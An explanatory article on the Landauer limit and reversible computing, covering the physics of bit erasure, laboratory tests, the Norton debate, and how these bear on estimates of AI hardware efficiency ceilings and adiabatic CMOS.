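# Reversible computing and the Landauer limit in forecasts of compute headroom

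## Why erasing information costs energy, and how a computer can avoid erasing it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how much computing the world will be able to run, which is limited partly by electricity. Forecasters therefore ask how many more operations per joule of energy physics allows. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, that is, resets the bit to a fixed value without using any record of what it held. Physicists call this minimum the Landauer limit. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. If so, the Landauer limit caps operations per joule only for computers that erase bits. Engineers who try to build computers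 that avoid erasing bits call their field reversible computing.

### Where the bound comes from

Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a ridge. The left valley stands for 0 and the right valley for 1. To set the bit to 1, someone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the ridge, then brake it on the way down to recover all the energy the push took. If the particle is already on the right, there is nothing to do. These two cases need different routines, but a computer applies the same routine whatever the data.

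Landauer showed that the same push cannot bring the particle to the right-hand valley from both starting points without friction. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so reversing the motion would have to take the particle from the same state to two different states. Some friction is therefore necessary, and it produces heat.

The amount of heat follows from entropy. A system that may be in any of W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before the reset the bit has two equally likely states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards it has one, and k ln 1 is zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids the total entropy of a closed system to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat Q, in the amount Q/T. Hence

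Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.0179 electronvolts. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Landauer cautioned that his reasoning gives a minimum and does not guarantee that any device can reach it.

John von Neumann had already given the same figure in a 1949 lecture, as the energy dissipated in every elementary act of information, according to Bennett (1982) in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*. Landauer's reasoning ties the dissipation to the loss of information, so operations that lose none could avoid it.

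### AND loses information, the Toffoli gate keeps it

Landauer called a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs. The AND gate, a basic part of ordinary chips, is an example:

| p | q | p AND q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the circuit's four possible inputs give 0, so the input can't be recovered from an output of 0. If the inputs are random and the circuit keeps only the output, two bits of information go in and 0.81 of a bit comes out. Losing the other 1.19 bits releases at least 0.82 kT of heat.

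The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, has three inputs (p, q and r) and three outputs. It passes p and q through unchanged and flips r only when p and q are both 1.

| p, q, r in | p, q, r out |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Each of the eight patterns appears exactly once on the right, so the output always determines the input. Applying the gate a second time restores the original input. If r is set to 0 beforehand, the third output is p AND q, and the other two outputs preserve p and q. Given a supply of bits with known values, Toffoli gates can compute anything that conventional gates can. Landauer's paper already describes a three-bit device of this sort.

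### Two meanings of "reversible"

A process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no net entropy, while logical reversibility concerns only the map from inputs to outputs. *The power of being explicit* (2018) denies any causal connection between the two and says that engineers could, in principle, carry out either kind of logical operation in either kind of physical process. Much of the writing on the subject nevertheless concludes that a logically irreversible step must also be thermodynamically irreversible.

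Bennett explains this by considering the same slow reset of a tiny magnet to 0 in two situations. In the first, the magnet holds a random bit that nobody knows. The reset turns kT ln 2 of work into heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings by k ln 2. The magnet's entropy falls by the same amount, so the total does not change. Reversing the manipulation returns the work and leaves the bit random and unknown again. This erasure is therefore logically irreversible but thermodynamically reversible. *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for any erasure slow enough to stay in balance with its surroundings.

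In the second situation the magnet holds a known bit, such as one that a program computed from known data. The same manipulation still releases kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings, but the bit's entropy is already zero, so it cannot fall to offset the increase in the surroundings' entropy. *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* compares this to letting a gas expand freely, without making it do any work, and then doing work to compress it again.

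A processor normally computes its intermediate results from data it already holds, then overwrites them as if they were random. This wastes energy, because a procedure that used that data could clear the bits without dissipating the energy that erasing random bits requires.

### Bennett's construction

Landauer considered a machine that saves everything but doubted it would be useful. Each reversible AND needs a fresh 0 and leaves extra bits behind, so a long program fills the memory with unneeded bits. Setting those zeros in advance also requires erasing, so the erasing happens when the program is loaded instead of when it runs.

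Bennett noticed that a computer can remove the clutter by running the computation that produced it backwards. The machine first computes the answer while keeping a history. It then copies the answer onto blank memory, because the reversal will turn the original answer back into the input. Finally, it runs the first stage in reverse, which computer scientists now call uncomputation.

To add 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the adder first computes the carry from the right-hand column (1 AND 1 = 1) and a partial sum for the left-hand column, before the carry (1 + 0 = 1). These two scratch bits are the history. The adder then uses them and the inputs to form the answer, 100, which is 4 in binary.

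| Moment | Inputs | Scratch bits | Answer | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11, 01 | 00 | 000 | 000 |
| After computing | 11, 01 | 11 | 100 | 000 |
| After copying | 11, 01 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| After running backwards | 11, 01 | 00 | 000 | 100 |

In the last stage, the machine applies the same gates in reverse order. Each gate flips back the bits it flipped before, so the scratch space ends up blank without any erasure. Copying also loses no information, because the target bit starts as a known 0 and the two matching bits can always be turned back into one bit and a blank.

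Bennett proved that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute without erasing information. The reversible version has three tapes, for work, history and output, and at each step it writes the number of the rule it has just applied on the history tape. It takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary machine and, for long jobs, needs a lot of temporary memory.

What remains at the end is the input and the copied answer. In the example that is seven bits, and erasing them one by one would cost 7 kT ln 2. A more careful owner can do better. The answer follows from the inputs, so the machine can repeat the addition and cancel the copy against the result, which leaves four bits of input. If those came from a random source and no other copy exists, their erasure costs 4 kT ln 2, and no trick avoids it. Bennett makes the same point with seven identical tapes of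 random digits: six can cancel to blanks, and the last has nothing left to cancel against. (There is an exception where the output determines the input. A machine that keeps the 3 and the 4 can dispose of the 1 reversibly, because subtraction gives it back.)

The energy needed for erasure therefore depends on the size of the input and output, not on the number of steps between them. For a computation of a billion steps on a short input, this is far less than the energy needed to erase information at every step. However, the machine must use this energy again for each new job, and the physicist David Wolpert has based an objection on this point.

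Logical reversibility removes only the obstacle that Landauer identified, so the hardware must still avoid wasting energy in other ways. Bennett's 1982 review compares two idealised designs. In one, from Edward Fredkin and Toffoli, billiard balls carry the signals and bounce off fixed mirrors, in principle at full speed and with no energy loss. But each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, and even the smallest errors quantum mechanics allows would ruin the computation after a few dozen collisions. In the other, thermal jostling moves the parts back and forth while a weak force makes them drift forward. Bennett thought this design more realistic, though its energy losses approach zero only as its speed does.

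### Laboratory tests

For half a century the evidence for the bound was only theoretical. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in detail the first direct test, from 2012. The bit was a silica bead, one micrometre in radius, in water. A laser switched rapidly between two spots, creating two energy valleys with a ridge between them. When the ridge was higher than 8 kT, the bead would cross it unaided only about once every 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the ridge to about 2.2 kT, moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the 0 side, and raised the ridge again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and averaged it over a few hundred runs at each setting.

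Slower cycles gave off less heat, and the trend pointed to 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow one, close to the theoretical kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. The agreement is looser than these figures suggest, because the error bars were ±0.15 kT, the bead finished in the correct valley at most about 95% of the time, and the average covered only the successful runs. In the slowest cycle, which took 40 seconds, about a fifth of the runs failed before the ridge went back up. The mean heat over all the 40-second runs was 0.26 kT, which is below kT ln 2 but still above 0.19 kT, the theoretical minimum for an erasure that unreliable.

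Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed most of these doubts. A camera located a 200-nanometre particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer set voltages that pushed it as if it sat in a double valley of whatever shape the experimenters chose. They made the ridge between the valleys 13 kT high, enough for complete erasure. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the ridge in the same way but left out the tilt that drives the particle to one side, so two possible states remained two. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the most persuasive part of the experiment because it ties the work to merging states rather than moving the particle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews a test with a similar result in an electrical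 circuit, where moving charge through a resistor without erasing known information took much less energy than kT ln 2.

The newest study, *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026), examines how the work needed to erase a bit depends on speed. The bit is stored as the deflection, to one side or the other, of a micromechanical cantilever that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. The group had already come within 1% of the Landauer limit on this device, in erasures lasting roughly a fifth of a second. They find that for slow erasures, the excess work over kT ln 2 is inversely proportional to the time allowed. For erasures as short as one vibration, about a millisecond, a way of driving the cantilever found by machine learning took a quarter of the work of the simple method. When erasure is too fast for heat to escape, the theoretical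 minimum work is kT instead of kT ln 2.

These memories are very slow compared with a processor that runs billions of cycles a second. The energy figures also include only the work done on the particle or cantilever. Jun and colleagues explicitly exclude the energy used by the camera, computer and lamp.

### Norton's objection

An experiment can show that one way of erasing a bit dissipates about kT ln 2 of heat, but it takes a proof to show that no other way dissipates less. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the existing proofs are bad. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he argues that they usually rest on one of two false assumptions: that erasure must compress the range of physical states open to the memory, or that uncertainty about random data is a form of thermodynamic entropy. The second objection applies directly to the textbook derivation,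 because the bit held a definite value all along and so, in his view, never had k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy to lose. Norton adds that the idealised steps the field takes for granted could be combined into a device that erases without dissipating any heat and violates the second law.

Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, base their answer on the second law of thermodynamics. They defend an earlier proof by Ladyman and others that a machine that violated Landauer's principle could be used to violate the second law.

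Norton has since granted part of the principle. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), Norton accepts a positive minimum dissipation for "strong" erasure, in which one fixed procedure resets the bit and leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit held. "Weak" erasure, which may leave a trace in the surroundings, has no such minimum. In the case of practical interest, the trace would be hidden in a slight difference of heating, but Norton knows of no procedure that would do this. Norton still claims that erasure is a side issue, because at molecular scale the main source of dissipation in any process is the entropy it must create to stop thermal jiggling from undoing it.

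Myrvold (2020) answers that claim in *Shakin' All Over* with a proof that accounts for fluctuations. If one procedure takes n distinguishable states to the same final state, the dissipation averaged over those starting states is at least k ln n, or k ln 2 for a bit. Myrvold calculates dissipation from each definite starting value, as with Bennett's known bit, so the result does not conflict with the reversible erasure of an unknown bit. Myrvold concedes that the theorem bears on the extra dissipation from logical irreversibility only if nearly reversible processes exist, and argues that fluctuations do not rule them out.

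Much of the disagreement seems to come from which dissipation each side counts. Myrvold treats the fields and pistons that drive the process as given from outside and leaves out their dissipation, while Norton includes the system and its whole environment. The laboratory tests cannot settle the matter because they leave out the same dissipation as Myrvold. Norton's objection does not add headroom to a forecast. If he is right, the practical floor for erasure lies above kT ln 2, and every step of a reversible machine has a similar floor.

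## The view that the Landauer limit caps AI hardware

Forecasters who use the Landauer limit divide a joule by kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and then by the number of bits that one arithmetic operation erases. They treat the result as the most operations a chip could ever perform per joule. The usual unit is FLOP/J, floating-point operations per joule, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers at a stated precision, such as 8 bits. The result depends far more on how many bits an operation erases and on what else in a chip gives off heat than on the value of kT ln 2, so published ceilings differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

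### Forethought's estimate

The highest estimate comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note by Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. It put the chips of March 2025 at about 10^13 FLOP/J, so the limit was about 6.5 orders of magnitude higher, a factor of three million.

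Chip efficiency is one of three sources of growth in the note, and not the largest. The note estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. This estimate starts from a guess that a human brain does 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, while training a future GPT-6 might take 10^29, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than the brain's, could add another 4 to 10. Building more chips could add about 5 orders of magnitude if the energy comes from Earth. AI's share of world electricity, then 0.1–0.3%, could rise a hundredfold, and solar power could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Capturing all the Sun's output would add 9 more orders of magnitude.

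On these figures, the Landauer limit applies to about 6 of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth. If chips stopped improving at the limits of current technology, which Forethought estimates are about 2 orders of magnitude away, the total would still be 19 orders of magnitude.

Algorithmic progress has also dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, which used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. That is less than a thousandth of Forethought's tentative figure for GPT-6. Hardware still matters for finding better algorithms, and Kaplan ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

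### A model of transistors and wires

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, ask a narrower question. How efficient can chips become if engineers go on building them from CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present chips? The three worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Their model adds the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging the wires between them:

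E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches in one operation. Each switch also charges a wire of length L. C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) per metre, and V is the supply voltage. The paper gives a range for each quantity in the best possible CMOS chip working at 4-bit precision.

| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
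|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 10 to 350 times kT ln 2, for reliability |
| N | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier circuit, up to one with heavy overheads |
| C | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre | Today's value, down to a tenth of it |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing between transistors |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | The lowest practical voltage, up to an industry projection |

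The lower figure for N comes from a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch in each operation. Real chips have far more transistors per operation. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when the authors wrote, has about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, though some of them serve other number formats. The authors found that current leaking through idle transistors is too small to matter in most cases.

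At the geometric midpoint of every range, transistors and wires each lose about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, or about 18,000 times kT ln 2. The wires lose energy because they are charged and then discharged to ground, not because information is erased, so they would keep the ceiling on energy efficiency low even if every transistor worked at the Landauer limit.

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges by drawing values from them at random many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits, uncertain by a factor of about 5 in either direction. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the precision, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy and its ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. That is 207 times the 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J that the H100 achieves, and Ho and colleagues see an even chance that progress stops before reaching it.

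Some of that headroom is probably gone. The efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling about every 2.7 years. If that pace continued after the H100's launch in 2022, the best chips of 2026 are nearly three times as efficient as the H100 and can improve about 75-fold more before reaching the ceiling. At the same pace, later chips would reach it in the early 2040s.

In a summary on Epoch's website, Ho and colleagues use the ceiling to estimate a limit on training compute. A year-long run that used as much energy as the world did in 2021, 5 × 10^20 joules, could perform about 10^35 operations at 16 bits, ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4. Nobody will use that much energy on one model, but even 1% of it would allow 10^33 operations. They write that going beyond 10^35 would probably require a radical change such as adiabatic computing, in which circuits change their voltages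 gradually and recover most of the signal energy.

Ho and colleagues state that their result holds only for circuits that lose nearly all the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches. They exclude reversible devices, so their result is not a ceiling on computing in general.

### How many erasures an operation needs

The CMOS ceiling at 8 bits is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, roughly 25,000 times lower than Forethought's. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows where the gap comes from.

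The smallest circuit in the CMOS model makes 30 switches per 4-bit operation, which scales to about 120 for 8 bits. If each switch dissipated only kT ln 2, an operation would take 3.4 × 10^-19 joules and the ceiling would be about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/J. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites a direct count of erasures in digital multipliers by Hänninen and colleagues, in which the most efficient design erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits when n is 8. The ceiling falls much further if each switch dissipates 1 electronvolt (eV), which is about 56 times kT ln 2 and roughly what a conventional circuit needs to keep its bits reliable.

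| Assumption about one 8-bit operation | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Orders of magnitude above 10^13 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 |
| 120 switches at kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^18 | 5.5 |
| 512 erasures at kT ln 2 | 7 × 10^17 | 4.8 |
| 120 switches at 1 eV | 5 × 10^16 | 3.7 |
| Typical result of the CMOS model, wires included | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.1 |

Forethought describes its 10 erasures as an estimate for non-reversible computing, but an ordinary digital circuit could not get by on so few. An 8-bit multiplier of the standard kind begins with 64 AND gates, one for each pairing of a digit from one number with a digit from the other, and passes their outputs to a bank of adders. A conventional chip later overwrites all of those outputs, which makes 64 erasures before the adders have done anything. To lose only the 8 bits by which the inputs exceed the output, the chip would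 have to clear its intermediate results by uncomputation. In other words, it would need reversible logic inside each operation and would erase only at the end. (A device that multiplied in a single physical step might also manage it. Carlsmith mentions analogue circuits that multiply with 4 to 8 transistors, where a digital design needs about 3,000.)

So the 6.5 orders of magnitude already include substantial gains from reversible computing. A forecaster who adds the advantage of reversible over conventional logic to that number counts part of the advantage twice.

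### The dispute over reliable bits

The 1 eV figure was central to a 2023 argument on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, had estimated that the human brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit. If so, an AI that designed its own hardware would have much room to overtake us. Jacob Cannell replied that the brain is already close to the limit.

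Cannell's argument starts from the fact that a bit is reliable only if the energy barrier holding it is high compared with the thermal noise around it. For a barrier of energy E, the chance of an error is roughly e^(-E/kT). At room temperature, a barrier of 0.02 eV, about the size of kT ln 2, leaves the bit wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is around one in a hundred, and at 1 eV the formula gives about 2 × 10^-17. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so if a tenth of them switched in each cycle, 1 eV bits would still produce a couple of hundred errors every second. Cannell also argued that brains and chips unavoidably lose energy in their wiring.

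DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, answered that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but that this energy does not all have to be dissipated. A device can recover part of it when erasing the bit, and must dissipate only kT ln 2. The feedback-trap experiment by Jun and colleagues supports this, at least for slow erasure, which took far less energy than the height of the barrier. Moving a bit does not erase it, so wires have no thermodynamic minimum; a hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without dissipating energy.

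Cannell thought optical links were too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconducting links were impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil agreed about optics but replied that these are engineering problems that someone may later solve, and that calling them thermodynamic limits makes them seem more fundamental than they are.

Cannell responded that every conventional computer does throw away its whole signal energy, and that the claim had only ever been about those computers. When another commenter complained that the shorthand was misleading, Cannell agreed that it should read "limits for conventional computation" and accepted that reversible machines could eventually do better.

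For a forecast about conventional chips, 1 eV is a sensible number, well inside the range of about 0.2 to 6 eV that Ho and colleagues allow for one switch, but it does not limit hardware that recovers its signal energy. DaemonicSigil's estimate of 0.32 eV as the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is weaker. It counts only the 16 bits of input, so it leaves out the energy used inside the multiplier, as Forethought's calculation does. Cannell objected to it for much the same reason.

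### Bounding the brain

Carlsmith used the limit to put an upper bound on the computing an AI would need to match a human brain, rather than on what hardware can do. The brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, which is enough energy to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and a computer can reproduce each one with one FLOP, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second would be enough.

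Neither supposition follows from Landauer's principle. For instance, factoring the product of two primes loses no information, because the factors determine the product. In theory it requires no erasure, even though it takes a great many FLOPs.

Most of the experts whose views Carlsmith reports on this question thought the bound would hold with orders of magnitude to spare. One was Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University. In Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he calls it a reasonable but loose upper bound and likens it to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Neurons are very wasteful relative to the Landauer limit, since a single spike in the cortex dissipates at least 10^10 kT. Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing,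 was less sure about the bound and thought that some processes in the brain might come close to thermodynamic reversibility.

Carlsmith found the evidence of waste more persuasive than the limit itself, and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough. The bound is about seven million times higher.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Because kT ln 2 is proportional to temperature, erasing a bit should take less energy as the universe cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, use this to explain why we see no aliens. The background radiation that fills space is at about 3 kelvin today and will reach a minimum near 3 × 10^-30 kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore gather its resources early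 and "aestivate" (sleep through the heat) until the universe is cold. Sandberg et al. conclude that reversible computing would not remove the reason to wait, because correcting errors and preparing blank memory still require erasure.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute this in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They point out that erasing a bit means moving k ln 2 of entropy somewhere else, which takes kT ln 2 of energy only if the entropy has to go into a heat bath at temperature T. Today's universe is full of matter that is out of equilibrium and can take up entropy at any time. For example, an ideal engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power erasures until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it erases depends on how far from equilibrium the two bodies were initially, not on the temperature of deep space. On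 this account, until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has run that matter down to equilibrium, it has no reason to wait.

On Earth, cooling a chip below the temperature of its surroundings does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, because, as Sandberg and colleagues note, the cooling takes work. A chip at 3 kelvin could erase a bit with a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature, but a perfect refrigerator would need k × 297 × ln 2 of work to move the resulting heat to a room at 300 kelvin. Adding the k × 3 × ln 2 for the erasure brings the total to k × 300 × ln 2, the same as for erasing the bit at room temperature.

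## The view that reversible hardware can pass the cap

Michael Frank has argued for more than twenty years that computers can keep getting more efficient after conventional chips stop improving, if engineers design circuits that recover their signal energy instead of turning it into heat. Frank helped build reversible chips as a student at MIT in the 1990s and later worked on them at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. In 2024 Frank joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that hopes to sell reversible chips, and now has a financial interest in the conclusion. The argument is based on how transistors work, and most of it would hold even if Landauer had been wrong.

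### Why conventional chips should stall early

A transistor is a switch that a small voltage turns on and off. Thermal motion pushes some electrons through even when the transistor is off. Frank (2004), in *Reversible Computing*, points out that each tenfold reduction in this leakage takes at least 60 millivolts at room temperature, whatever the material. A switch that passes a million times more current when on than when off therefore needs at least 0.36 volts.

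A logic signal is the charge on a wire and the transistors it controls. The signal holds an energy of ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage, and a conventional circuit loses that much each time the signal changes. Frank (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, expects a single conducting channel inside a transistor to switch with about 80 kT by 2037, close to the minimum for reliable operation. But a signal must drive far more than one channel. A transistor has up to four channels and a simple gate has two transistors, while wiring and the gates further along multiply the energy by another 30 to 40. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, therefore expect the smallest typical signals to level off around 2030 at about 2 × 10^-16 joules, or 70,000 times kT ln 2.

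The semiconductor industry's own roadmaps support the same conclusion. *Industry perspective* (Frank and Edwards, 2025) reports that the roadmaps project the efficiency of logic gates will only about double over the next dozen years. In the 2023 talk, Frank and Edwards estimated that perhaps another factor of 4 remained after that before thermal noise became a problem. Epoch's 200-fold estimate is higher partly because it also allows for chips that use fewer transistors per operation.

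Heat makes the problem worse because manufacturers will keep packing more transistors onto chips. By 2037 a chip could do about 15 times as much work per unit of area, but a processor that now gives off 700 watts would give off 5,600. Keeping the power constant would mean slowing a 3.2-gigahertz clock to 440 megahertz.

IBM's latest manufacturing process, announced in June 2026, tests this pessimism, but press reports differ on its efficiency. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that it is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2021 process. Greene (2026), in *This is the next jump in technology*, reports that it uses 70% less energy than the current generation, which would make it 3.3 times as efficient rather than 1.7 times. The lower figure is consistent with Frank's view, but the higher one would mean that IBM had improved efficiency more in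 five years than the roadmaps project for twelve.

### Changing a voltage gradually

Frank's alternative is adiabatic switching. When a conventional circuit connects an uncharged wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V, current surges through the resistance of the transistor and the wire. The supply delivers CV² of energy, half of which is stored on the wire while the other half becomes heat. When the circuit later connects the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

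Suppose instead that the supply starts at zero and rises steadily over a time t. The wire's voltage keeps pace with it, so the charge Q = CV flows as a small, steady current Q/t. A current I heats a resistance at the rate I²R, so the loss over the whole ramp is

E = (Q/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

Lowering the supply at the same rate takes the stored energy back. Compared with an abrupt change, a ramp cuts the loss by a factor of t/2RC. (The formula holds only when t is much longer than RC. For faster ramps, the loss approaches the usual ½CV².)

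For example, in a wire with a capacitance of 0.4 femtofarads and a resistance of 10,000 ohms, abruptly changing the signal by 1 volt loses 200 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). This is about the level at which Frank and Edwards expect the energy of conventional signals to stop falling. The wire's time constant, RC (resistance times capacitance), is 4 picoseconds. Changing the voltage steadily over 0.4 nanoseconds, a hundred times RC, loses 4 attojoules, 50 times less.

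The formula suggests that a slow enough ramp would lose almost nothing, but the transistors leak the whole time. If the leakage in this example is 1 nanowatt, the losses are:

| Ramp time (nanoseconds) | Lost in resistance (attojoules) | Lost to leakage (attojoules) | Total (attojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 40 | 40 |

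Because of leakage, the total loss is lowest at the speed where the two losses are equal. Cutting leakage a hundredfold would reduce the minimum total loss tenfold, but the circuit would have to run ten times slower to reach that minimum.

Such a circuit uses a strong signal without losing all its energy, as DaemonicSigil said a reliable device could. In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005), Frank concludes that engineers can even make signals stronger and still waste less energy, and knows of no physical law that sets a minimum for the fraction lost.

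### Why the logic has to be reversible

A gradual ramp works only if the supply and the wire start at the same voltage. If a transistor turns on with a voltage across it, charge rushes through and the energy becomes heat. Frank (2003), in *Common Mistakes in Adiabatic Logic Design and How to Avoid Them*, therefore tells designers never to turn on a transistor with a voltage across it and never to turn one off while current flows through it. Many circuits that engineers called adiabatic broke one of these rules.

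A circuit that obeys them cannot erase a bit. To clear a wire that may hold either value, it would have to connect the wire to zero volts without knowing whether the wire was already there. A random bit is at the high voltage half the time, so the average loss is half of ½CV². In the example that is 100 attojoules, or about 35,000 times kT ln 2. (The laboratory erasures came close to kT ln 2 because the experimenters slowly reshaped the memory itself, which standard logic gates do not do.)

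If the circuit still has a copy of the bit, or the data that determine it, the circuit can match the supply voltage to the wire's and then lower it slowly. This is Bennett's uncomputation, applied to each wire. It is why reversible logic can save energy even in circuits that are still tens of thousands of times above the Landauer limit, so a forecaster can't dismiss it just because today's chips are nowhere near that limit.

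Frank and Edwards modelled how much energy reversible computing could save in late-2030s CMOS, with each kind of circuit running at its most efficient speed.

| Circuit | Energy lost per signal change (attojoules) |
|---|---|
| Conventional, standard voltage | 240 |
| Conventional, 0.245 volts | 40 |
| Conventional, most efficient voltage | 9.8 |
| Adiabatic, standard voltage | 0.76 |
| Adiabatic, 0.245 volts (its most efficient) | 0.099 |

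At 0.245 volts, the adiabatic circuit is about 400 times as efficient as the conventional one. The advantage falls to about 100 times if the conventional circuit runs at its own best voltage, though its signals would then be so weak that thermal noise might corrupt them. Even at its best, the adiabatic circuit dissipates 34 times kT ln 2, so none of this gain comes from going below the Landauer limit.

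These results come from a rough model that leaves out leakage through the insulation of the transistor's gate and the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. The largest gains appear when a whole chip runs on about a hundredth of a watt, whereas an AI processor uses hundreds of watts. Frank and Edwards present the results as preliminary and list a matrix multiplier for AI among the designs they would like to study next.

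### From Caltech to a dozen test chips

In 1985 Charles Seitz and colleagues at Caltech had working circuits that recovered energy, but were unsure whether such circuits could carry out arbitrary logic. Koller and Athas conjectured in 1992 that reversible circuits could not feed their results back into themselves. Younis and Knight at MIT showed otherwise in 1993 with the first fully adiabatic CMOS logic that could run as a pipeline, where each stage passes on its result and takes in new data.

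Their circuit pairs every gate with a second gate that computes the inverse function. The first gate produces a result from its input. The second recomputes the input from that result, takes over the input wire at a matching voltage, and ramps the wire back to neutral. The stage is then ready for new data, and no transistor has discharged an unknown bit.

Frank and other students at MIT built several reversible chips between 1996 and 1999. *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path* shows two of them, FlatTop from 1996 and a processor called Pendulum from 1999. The chips showed that a whole machine could be designed this way, which some computer architects had doubted. Their energy efficiency was less impressive. In *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005), Frank estimated that the transistors the group was using in 1998 lost 0.77 electronvolts for every kilohertz of operating speed. A newer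 process and circuit style cut this to 0.003, but at a gigahertz that is still 3,000 electronvolts, more than twice the energy of the conventional signals expected in 2030.

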